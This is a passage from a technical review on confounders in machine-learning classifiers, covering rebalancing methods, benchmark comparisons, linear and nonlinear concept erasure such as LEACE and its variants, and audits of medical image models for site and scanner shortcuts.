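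**Last-layer retraining**, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced as Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), starts from a network trained in the usual way. The developer freezes every layer except the last and retrains that one on a small balanced set. The method assumes that the network has already learned to detect the true signal but gives the confounder too much weight. The balanced set should consist of images the network has not trained on.

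**Just Train Twice** (JTT) does not use confounder labels in training. The developer trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with those examples counted several times. If the first model recognised only the hospital, its errors would be the 200 healthy patients at A and the 200 diseased patients at B, and counting each four times would balance the data exactly. But if the first model also used the lungs, its errors would include X-rays that are simply hard to read.

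| Method | Confounder labels needed for training |
|---|---|
| Balancing | All examples, or enough to build a balanced set |
| Back-door adjustment | All training examples |
| Group DRO | All training examples |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set |
| Just Train Twice | None |

None of the methods needs the confounder's value at prediction time. However, developers usually choose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires confounder labels for that data, even with Just Train Twice.

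### Text classifiers when the source reverses

Tan and colleagues compared these methods in DeconDTN-Toolkit, released in May 2026. They measured the link with a parameter α, the rate of positive labels in one source divided by the rate in the other:

log₁₀ α = log₁₀ [ P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) ].

They set log₁₀ α to −0.6 in training. Since both labels and both sources were equally common, about 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive, as in the two-hospital example. They varied log₁₀ α from −1 to 1 in the test data and used +0.6 as the main test of a reversal.

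Three of Tan and colleagues' datasets combine texts from different sources. In the first, a model identifies drug abuse in clinical notes from two institutions. In the second, it predicts death in hospital from the notes of patients admitted through the emergency room or by another route. In the third, it detects hate speech in machine-assisted or synthetic text and in posts from a white supremacist forum. In three more datasets, the confounder is an attribute: the patient's sex, whether a passage is fiction, or whether a comment mentions Black people. For each method and dataset, Tan and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for BERT and trained it five times with the best combination.

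| Method | Drug abuse | Death in hospital | Hate speech | Average, three source datasets | Average, three attribute datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Last-layer retraining | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
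| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Group DRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

The figures are worst-group accuracies after the reversal. LISA blends pairs of examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. Tan and colleagues mention an argument that its gains may come from implicitly balancing the data. Downsampling had the best average in both datasets, even though it discarded 60% of the training texts. Its advantage was small on the drug-abuse notes, where ordinary training already did well. On the hospital-death notes, even downsampling did worse than random guessing, which would be right about half the time in every group.

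In this comparison, a "group" appears to be a source, and not a combination of source and label. Resampling changes how many texts each combination contributes but not what kind of texts they are, so a fixed model's accuracy on a combination should stay about the same. Its accuracy on a whole source does change. If a model is right on a share a₁ of the positive texts from a source and a₀ of the negative ones, and a share r of the source's texts are positive, then

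accuracy on the source = r·a₁ + (1 − r)·a₀.

This explains why accuracy before the reversal did not predict accuracy after it. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on a source in which 20% of texts are positive. If it is right on 80% of both positive and negative texts, a reversal does not change its accuracy. If it labels every text from that source negative, its accuracy falls to 20%. The formula also helps to explain why α did predict accuracy after the reversal. With equal numbers of each label and source, r is α/(1 + α) for one source and 1/(1 + α) for the other, so changing α changes r, and the accuracy on each source changes linearly with r. A developer who has source labels can estimate the effect of a reversal by measuring a₁ and a₀ on the original test data.

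Group DRO and IRM (which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across environments) may have done badly because the toolkit uses the sources as the groups for both. A model that recognises only the source is wrong on 20% of the training texts from each source, so Group DRO has no worse group to prioritise. With four groups, one for each combination of source and label, the same model would be wrong on every text in two of them. IRM has a similar problem. A model that gives one label a probability of 80% in one source and 20% in the other is already the best possible source-based model within each, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform with better-chosen groups.

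The choice of settings may also have worsened some methods' results. Tan and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation texts with the same link as the training texts. If the groups are sources, this favors settings that lead a model to use the shortcut.

The main comparison omits back-door adjustment because the method is not intended for deep networks that adjust all their weights during training. With default settings, it scored 0.52 on the drug-abuse notes, far below ordinary training. This is probably because its success with logistic regression depended on a penalty that shrank the weights of individual words, and a deep network can combine the same words in many other ways.

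### Image classifiers with eight examples per minority group

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested methods for images under much harsher conditions. Four of their five image collections had 800 training and 200 validation images each. They made two versions of each collection, one in which the confounder matched the label in 98% of the images of both classes and one in which it was unbalanced in only one class. Each minority group had 8 training and 2 validation images. The fifth collection was of microscope images of ovarian follicles, and its natural confounder was size. Follicles at a later stage of growth tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion for identifying the stage.

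Besides last-layer retraining and Group DRO, they tested three methods that draw on explanations of a model's decisions. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC suppress the direction that represents the confounder inside the network. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates new training images in four steps:

1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to a training image that reverses the model's prediction.
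2. A teacher, which could be a human expert, decides whether the image's true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the model must have responded to something irrelevant, such as the background. The new image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains further on the enlarged dataset.

Many of the added images belong to the minority groups, the combinations that are rare in the data, so adding them weakens the link. The method can work even when the data contain no examples of a combination, which makes balancing, Group DRO and last-layer retraining impossible.

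| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

These are means over the nine datasets, with correct confounder labels for the methods that need them. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of them. It failed on one version of a dataset of tissue samples from two hospitals, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause, partly because judging the generated images requires expertise in pathology.

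The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Bender is one of its inventors, and the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD indirect access to information that the other methods lacked. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images from the original training set, most of which the network already classified perfectly, so there was almost no error to learn from. Last-layer retraining did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

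### Finding the groups and choosing the model

Delzer and Bender also tested what happens when nobody has labelled the confounder. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which maps how much each part of an image contributed to the model's decision and groups images with similar maps. Someone then examines the groups and decides what distinguishes them. One group might contain images that the model classified by a watermark, and another might contain images that it classified by the mouth of the person shown.

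SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect when the confounder was background brightness but unusable for four of the nine datasets, including both versions with gender as the confounder. In a dataset with watermarks of varying opacity, it assigned 30 images to one minority group, and only 20% of them had the right confounder label. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the groups by hand. They already knew which confounder to look for, unlike a developer facing an unknown one.

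SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a different feature. In the tissue dataset, it picked out images with a black bar across part of the picture, all of which belonged to the same class. In the hair-colour dataset, it often grouped people by background colour. Both features may have been real shortcuts that the researchers accidentally created by selecting such small samples.

Choosing a model remained difficult even with correct labels, especially for methods with more settings to tune. When a minority group has only two validation images, one image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. A model that guesses has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search over many settings can easily find one that succeeds by luck. On one version of the hair-colour dataset, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC acted on the first layer of the network, but test accuracy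 was highest when it acted on the sixth.

In both 2026 comparisons, validation data with the same confounding as the training data were a poor guide to choosing a model. Their results on training methods seem to conflict, since simple balancing did best for Tan and colleagues, while last-layer retraining on a balanced set was the weakest method for Delzer and Bender. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. Tan and colleagues' smallest source dataset had about 100 training texts in each minority combination, while most of Delzer and Bender's image datasets had 8 images in each. Downsampling one of those image datasets to equal groups would leave 32 of its 800 images. Tan and colleagues also started from a pretrained model, whereas Delzer and Bender trained their networks from scratch. Neither study tested both downsampling and CFKD, so it is unclear which would do better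 with a moderate number of minority examples.

### Several confounders at once

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a dataset of cars in which both the background and a nearby object were linked to the type of car. Methods that received labels only for the background reduced the model's reliance on it but often increased its reliance on the nearby object, which becomes the easiest remaining cue when the background no longer helps. The model would still appear to have improved on a test that reverses only the background.

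A developer who has labels for every confounder can try to balance them all, but the number of groups doubles with each two-valued confounder. If each one matches the label 80% of the time, independently of the others at a given label, downsampling to equal-sized groups keeps 40% of the data with one confounder, 16% with two and about 1% with five. Tan and colleagues describe a similar problem with a single confounder that has many rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses, because the rarest value limits how much data the developer can keep. Back-door adjustment does not discard data this way. *Robust Text Classification Under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) reports that it outperformed the baselines with one confounder and with several.

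### Confounders and targets on a continuous scale

Many confounders, such as brightness or air pollution, vary continuously. Tan and colleagues tested only confounders with two values and describe removing continuous ones as an open problem. Delzer and Bender had continuous confounders, including background brightness and watermark opacity, but split each into two groups at a threshold.

Balancing the labels within the dark and bright halves leaves some of the link between brightness and label. Suppose brightness is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the chance of a positive label equals the brightness. Among images darker than 0.5, 25% are positive. Reweighting can raise this to 50%, but the chance still varies within the dark half, from 25% at a brightness of 0.1 to 67% at 0.4. A network can measure brightness from the pixels, so it can still use it to predict the label. Narrower bands would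 reduce the remaining link but leave fewer examples in each.

A continuous target, such as a patient's age, causes a similar difficulty. Balancing and Group DRO need a limited number of groups, so if almost every example has a different target value, the developer has to divide the target into bands as well.

### How planted confounders differ from real ones

A planted confounder is often easier to separate from the target than a natural one. A watermark in the corner of a photograph covers different pixels from the person's mouth, so a method can remove it without affecting the evidence of a smile. The same method may still fail to remove signs of age from a brain scan, because age affects the tissue around the tumour.

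Resampling avoids this problem because it uses real texts and images in which the confounder and the target may be entangled. But it changes only how common each combination of confounder and target is. At a new hospital, the disease rate may differ, and so may the scanners, the patients and the way doctors write notes. A model that passes the resampling test could still fail because of these other differences. The test also covers only the confounder the researcher chose to reverse, so it would not reveal reliance on an accidental cue such as the black bars in the tissue images.

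The strength of a planted link is also arbitrary. Tan and colleagues trained with only one strength and in only one direction, and they cite evidence that results can depend on which source has the higher rate of positive labels. Completely reversing the link can expose a shortcut, but it does not show how much accuracy a model would lose in practice, because that depends on how far the link actually changes.

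## Experiments on erasing a confounder from learned representations

A developer can try to remove the confounder from the model's representation of each input instead of rebalancing the training data. A classifier trained on the cleaned representation should then be unable to use the hospital or the writer's gender as a shortcut. The four main techniques all need to be fitted on data with labels for the confounder. In experiments, they usually weakened the confounder but often left traces of it, damaged information about the target, or both.

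### Regressing the confounder out of each feature

The simplest technique treats each number in the representation as a separate feature. A linear regression predicts the feature from the confounder's value z, and the developer keeps only what the regression cannot explain:

x_clean = x − x̂(z).

With two hospitals, the prediction x̂(z) is the average at each hospital, so the developer subtracts each hospital's average from its patients' values. This also requires knowing every new patient's hospital.

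The two hospitals then have the same average, so a linear model can no longer use the feature to tell them apart. A nonlinear model sometimes can, and more easily than before. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) traces this to small differences in how a feature is distributed at each value of the confounder. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and equals 1 for 52% of patients at hospital A and 48% at hospital B.

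| Original value | After regression, hospital A | After regression, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.52 | −0.48 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The original feature carried almost no information about the hospital, but the four new values identify it perfectly. A decision tree, which splits data at thresholds, needs only three thresholds to recover the hospital. If 80% of patients at A and 20% at B have the disease, the tree can then predict the diagnosis with 80% accuracy. Continuous features can also reveal the hospital if their distributions are skewed. A few extreme values shift one group's average, and subtracting that average moves the rest of the group's values away from the other group's.

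As an extreme test, Hamdan and colleagues regressed out the target itself, which should leave nothing to predict. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, instead became more accurate on 7 of 10 standard datasets, as did small neural networks. In a heart-disease task with two yes-or-no features, the AUC of a decision tree rose from 0.74 to 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

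They then tried to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the speech of 126 people. Many people with ADHD also have depression, and a diagnostic model should not confuse the two. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.71 on the original 6,016 speech features. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC to 0.86, and regressing out the depression score alone raised it to 0.91. To check whether regression had uncovered a hidden sign of ADHD, the researchers shuffled each feature among the participants before regressing out depression. The shuffled features carried no information about who had ADHD, yet the AUC was still 0.84. Leakage of the depression score can therefore account for most of the apparent accuracy, and a clinic using the model might diagnose ADHD in people who are depressed.

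Hamdan and colleagues recommend comparing results with and without regression and treating any improvement as suspicious. They know of no test that can rule out leakage.

Regression has a related effect on image representations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays in which the target was a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and the confounder was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Regressing out the tube made it easier for a small neural network to detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the model that produced the representation. The average difference between patients with and without tubes partly reflects their diagnoses, so subtracting all of it overcorrects among patients with the same diagnosis.

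### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to remove the confounder while the network is learning. An encoder h turns the input into a representation, and a classifier c predicts the target from it. Another classifier, the adversary a, tries to predict the confounder from the same representation. If L is the prediction error, then

the adversary minimises L(a(h(x)), z),

the encoder and classifier minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ·L(a(h(x)), z).

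A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets both be trained together with the task predictor. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder. The same gradient therefore trains the adversary to predict the confounder and the encoder to make it harder to predict.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, gave early evidence that adversarial training can leave a confounder in the representation. They trained a network on 166,000 tweets to predict sentiment while hiding the author's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location and wording. The data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, the adversary, a classifier trained to predict race from the encoder's output, had an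 accuracy of 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it identified race with 56.0% accuracy. On another 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, accuracy was 59.7%. They found similar leaks when the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversary in training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
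|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

An adversary with chance accuracy shows only that one classifier is failing at one point in its training against the encoder. Suppose a number in the representation is high for one group of authors and low for the other. Once the adversary learns this rule, the encoder can make it fail by swapping high and low. The adversary learns the new rule, the encoder swaps again, and the adversary's accuracy fluctuates around 50% even though the number identifies the group throughout. A new classifier, trained after the encoder has stopped changing, can learn the final rule.

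Elazar and Goldberg did not show that this happened in their network. They ruled out overfitting, because the leak was also present in the training tweets. They also found rarer words in the tweets for which fresh classifiers consistently identified the author's race, perhaps because those words occurred too seldom in training for the encoder to adjust its treatment of them.

Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Using five adversaries at once reduced the leak in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn sentiment at all. Race was hard to remove because the race labels depended partly on the writers' words.

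Adversarial training worked better on microscope images of breast cancer cells. In *Adjusting for Confounding in Unsupervised Latent Representations of Images*, Glastonbury, Nellåker and colleagues (2018) wanted representations that showed how a drug acts on cells but not which of ten weekly batches the images came from. They classified each of 92 drug treatments by its three nearest neighbours in the representation.

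| | Before | After adversarial training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 64.1% | 35.9% | 31.5% |
| How the drug acts | 84.8% | 55.4% | 15.2% |

The remaining difference from chance in predicting the batch is only four treatments. This test also used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of the adversary, although it may miss information that a trained network would find. Accuracy in predicting the drug's action fell by 29 percentage points, which Glastonbury and colleagues take as a sign of how much batch information had raised it. Erasure could also have removed some real biological information, and testing the representations on a new batch would help show whether it did.

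### Projecting out what a probe finds

Iterative null-space projection works on a representation that a model has already learned. The developer trains a linear probe, a small classifier, to predict the confounder. The probe's score depends only on the part of the representation that lies along its weight vector w, so the developer deletes that part:

x_new = x − w(w·x) / ‖w‖².

The developer then trains another probe on the result, deletes its direction too, and continues until probes do no better than chance.

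The method assumes that w points only to the confounder. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can be false even when the target and confounder have separate features and the confounder's own features predict it perfectly. Training tends to favour the boundary farthest from its nearest examples, and using target features can increase that distance.

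Their example has one feature for profession and one for gender. The profession feature is +1 for engineers and −1 for nurses, and the gender feature is positive for men and negative for women. The men whose gender feature is closest to zero, at +1, are all engineers, and the women whose gender feature is closest to zero, at −1, are all nurses. Male nurses are at +3 or above, and female engineers are at −3 or below. A probe that uses only the gender feature identifies everyone's gender correctly, and the people nearest its boundary are 1 unit away. A probe that weights gender and profession equally is just as accurate, but the people nearest its boundary are 1.41 units away, so training selects it.

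Projecting out this slanted direction replaces the profession feature with (p − g)/2. The table shows how this affects a classifier that had used only profession and had classified everyone correctly.

| Person | p | g | Profession feature after projection | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineer | +1 | +2 | −0.5 | Nurse |
| Female engineer | +1 | −3 | +2 | Engineer |
| Male nurse | −1 | +3 | −2 | Nurse |
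| Female nurse | −1 | −2 | +0.5 | Engineer |

The classifier now calls both men nurses and both women engineers, so the attempt to remove gender has made a previously unbiased classifier depend on it. Another projection cannot fix this, because only one independent number remains, which mixes profession with gender.

The proof assumes a fixed representation with cleanly separated features, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those assumptions. They applied the method to text classifiers that had not learned to use the confounder, so correct removal would have left them unchanged. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences, with negation words as the confounder. Whenever the contradiction and negation labels were correlated, repeated projection eventually reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. Accuracy also fell below 60% for two tweet classifiers,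 one with race as the confounder and the other with gender.

Stopping the projections early was no safer. In a synthetic dataset with sentence length as the confounder, the length label matched the main label 80% of the time. By the time the main classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length altered the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any projection.

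These results also undermine a common way of interpreting models. Some researchers delete an attribute by projection and, if accuracy falls, conclude that the model had been using it. But Kumar and colleagues' classifiers lost accuracy even though they had not used the attribute.

The adversary used in adversarial training is also a probe. Kumar and colleagues prove that an adversary can be equally accurate on two encoders when only one has removed the confounder, and that training may produce the encoder that hasn't. In their experiments, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate the contradiction classifier's reliance on negation, and it did not significantly reduce reliance on the confounder in the other datasets.

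Probes can also give false positives. If the target and the confounder agree in 80% of examples, a probe can predict the confounder with 80% accuracy from the target's features alone, even after perfect removal. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by using balanced data, so the leaks they found were real.

### Closed-form linear erasure

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) uses averages instead of a probe. The paper that introduced it, *LEACE* (2023), proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at predicting the confounder if and only if every confounder group has the same average representation. The method makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that equalises the averages:

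r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the overall average. W rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, P picks out the directions in which the group averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. A two-valued confounder has only one such direction, so the representation loses one dimension. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and still did not erase the information completely.

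LEACE reduced accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, in a standard test that uses BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession, averaged over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier afterwards raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. LEACE's guarantee doesn't rule this out because it applies to the average representations of men and women across all biographies, whereas the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

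*The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports a clearer success from using LEACE to remove the language of a document from representations of Swiss court-case summaries. Searches for the matching summary in another language then succeeded more often in every case except one, where they were already perfect.

*LEACE* describes a procedure that erases an attribute at every layer of a large language model, starting with the lowest. Erasing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. An older linear method raised it to 3.24, which would have made the model seem far more dependent on parts of speech. Erasing random directions had no effect, which suggests that the error rose because the model lost part-of-speech information.

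The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. He and colleagues applied LEACE to 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, using four image models. On new photographs, linear classifiers could barely detect the erased attribute, with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

### Erasure when the target and confounder are correlated

LEACE avoids the collapse that Kumar and colleagues saw after many projections, but it still removes part of the target when the target and the confounder are correlated. In He and colleagues' X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. Suppose an ideal linear score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, with or without a tube. It averages 0.88 in images with tubes and 0.11 in the rest, and LEACE makes these averages equal. To separate the diagnoses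 equally well in both groups, the score must then be 0.77 lower for a patient with a tube than for a patient with the same diagnosis and no tube.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for two-valued labels. If the target and confounder are correlated, the confounder groups cannot have equal averages both overall and within each diagnosis, unless the representation loses all linear information about the target. They therefore propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages only within each diagnosis. It measures how the representation varies with the tube, once among patients with a collapsed lung and once among those without, and removes the two resulting directions. Equal averages within each diagnosis are a linear version of the weaker requirement described earlier, that the representation be independent of the confounder among examples with the same label.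 Fitting TC-LEACE requires the target and confounder labels, but it can then be applied to new images without them.

| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear or neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

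LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUC from 0.949 to 0.614 for collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated with a tube, and from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated ones. The neural network's AUC fell much less, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still present in a form that linear classifiers could not use. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear classifier's loss and left tubes about as detectable as LEACE did.

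The X-ray results also show that a fresh classifier, the check Elazar and Goldberg recommended, can miss a leak if it is evaluated on all patients together. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. Across all patients, a fresh classifier reached 0.804, below the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, which would suggest that it had learned nothing beyond the diagnosis.

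The evidence for TC-LEACE comes mainly from this one pair of labels, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. On the celebrity photographs, TC-LEACE helped only when the two attributes were strongly correlated. Balancing the data first would avoid the conflict, as it would with full erasure.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, take a different approach. Their method, SPLICE, equalises the overall averages as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between the representation and the target exactly as it was. If P is the projection and Σ denotes covariance, the two constraints are

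PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

They also prove that the extra constraint often makes no difference. If a developer retrains a linear classifier after erasure, with no penalty on large weights, SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions. This is because both delete the same direction, and the retrained classifier can compensate for any other difference between them. He and colleagues confirmed this on the X-rays, where the two methods' results differed by at most 0.009.

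SPLICE can help when the classifier stays fixed, as the last layer of a language model usually does. Holstege and colleagues tested how much more likely Llama models were to predict "he" than "she" after words such as "plumber", which is stereotypically male, and "waiter", which is male by definition. The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he".

| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
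|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Meaning | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meaning | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's effect, and SPLICE kept more of the legitimate effect of meaning. In Llama 2, SPLICE made that legitimate effect much stronger than it was originally, so preserving the covariance did not preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLICE sometimes fails when they apply it to middle layers.

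### Nonlinear erasure

To hide the confounder from neural networks as well, Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An encoder turns the original representation X into an erased one, R, and a decoder d rebuilds X from R and the confounder's label Z. Training minimises

‖X − d(R, Z)‖² + λ·HSIC(R, Z),

where HSIC is a measure of dependence that is zero only when R and Z are independent. Since the decoder receives Z separately, R can drop it without making the reconstruction worse.

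They tested the method on the biographies with 28 professions, using classifiers trained after erasure. On BERT, gender accuracy fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, was 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave similar results, with 57% for gender and 76% for profession. On a small LLaMA model, profession accuracy was 81%, but gender accuracy was still 63%.

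These results make Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion about nonlinear removal seem less definitive, because separately trained classifiers did little better than chance on three of the four models. The theoretical guarantee described earlier does not explain this success, since it requires the confounder to be independent of the remaining content, and gender and profession are correlated.

### Erasing a concept during fine-tuning

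Methods that work on a finished representation leave the network's weights unchanged. A developer could instead delete the confounder's direction from the activations, the network's internal values, while fine-tuning the model. Later layers would then receive no signal along that direction, so weight changes that strengthened it would not reduce the training error. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply subtracting a concept's direction is a special case of LEACE, valid when the activations average zero and have equal variance in every direction. For other activations, LEACE's rescaling is needed to keep the change as small as possible.

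*LEACE* proposes building erasure into pretraining or fine-tuning, but leaves open whether the model would then learn to encode the confounder nonlinearly, making the erasure ineffective. This might happen, because He and colleagues found that ordinary image models already encode attributes in ways that survive linear erasure.

GRASP, the method of Gilligan-Lee and colleagues described earlier, removes a pattern from the weight updates instead of the activations. It worked on the insecure-code task, but its guarantee does not cover associations already in the pretraining data, such as the one between gender and profession.

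## Audits of trained image models

In the experiments in the last two sections, the researchers already knew the confounder. Developers with a finished image model often don't, so they have to audit the model to find out what it relies on. Four tests are common, and each can miss some confounders.

| Test | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Try the model at a new site | Accuracy falls | Confounders present at every site |
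| Match cases and controls on recorded variables | Accuracy falls | Confounders that nobody recorded |
| Predict the suspected confounder from the image | The prediction succeeds | Whether the diagnostic model uses the confounder |
| Cover the relevant region | Accuracy stays above chance | Confounders inside that region |

Models need auditing even when their test results are good. *It's easy to fool yourself* (Narayanaswamy, Geraschenko et al., 2019) describes two biomedical datasets on which models performed well. One contained systematic errors from the way it was generated, and the other contained a signal unrelated to the task.

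### Testing at a new hospital

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on new patients from both sites and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana that had supplied no training images.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | 0.931 |
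| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score is higher than the score at either hospital because AUC compares every patient with pneumonia to every patient without it. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank the two patients correctly in roughly 73% of the comparisons. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861.

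The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to reflect the loss of this advantage more than any special difficulty with Indiana's patients, because the network did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals scored lower in Indiana, at 0.725 and 0.756.

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their disease rates, so Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in those rates. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

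| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger difference between the hospitals raised the score on the pooled test and appeared to lower it on the Indiana images. The evidence for the second effect is much weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest Indiana scores overlap.

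Testing a network at a new hospital cannot expose a shortcut that works at every hospital. For example, staff often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. A network that associates portable scans with pneumonia could perform well at any hospital and still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows which patients are too ill to move. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about chest tubes, the confounder in the collapsed-lung experiments described earlier.

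Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another of their networks correctly classified all 6,254 portable scans in a test set as coming from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient scans and 32.8% in the emergency scans. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency scans with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

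Accuracy can also fall at a new site for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For example, X-rays at Mount Sinai were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other sites. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025), a study protocol for an AI system that grades prostate biopsies, is designed to separate these causes. The test data are divided into three types: internal, partly external (a scanner model used in development but a new laboratory) and fully external (both new). One lead pathologist regrades a sample from every site, so that differences between local pathologists are not mistaken for failures of the model. The team also fixes the model's design and all its settings before running it on the validation data.

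### COVID-19 detectors

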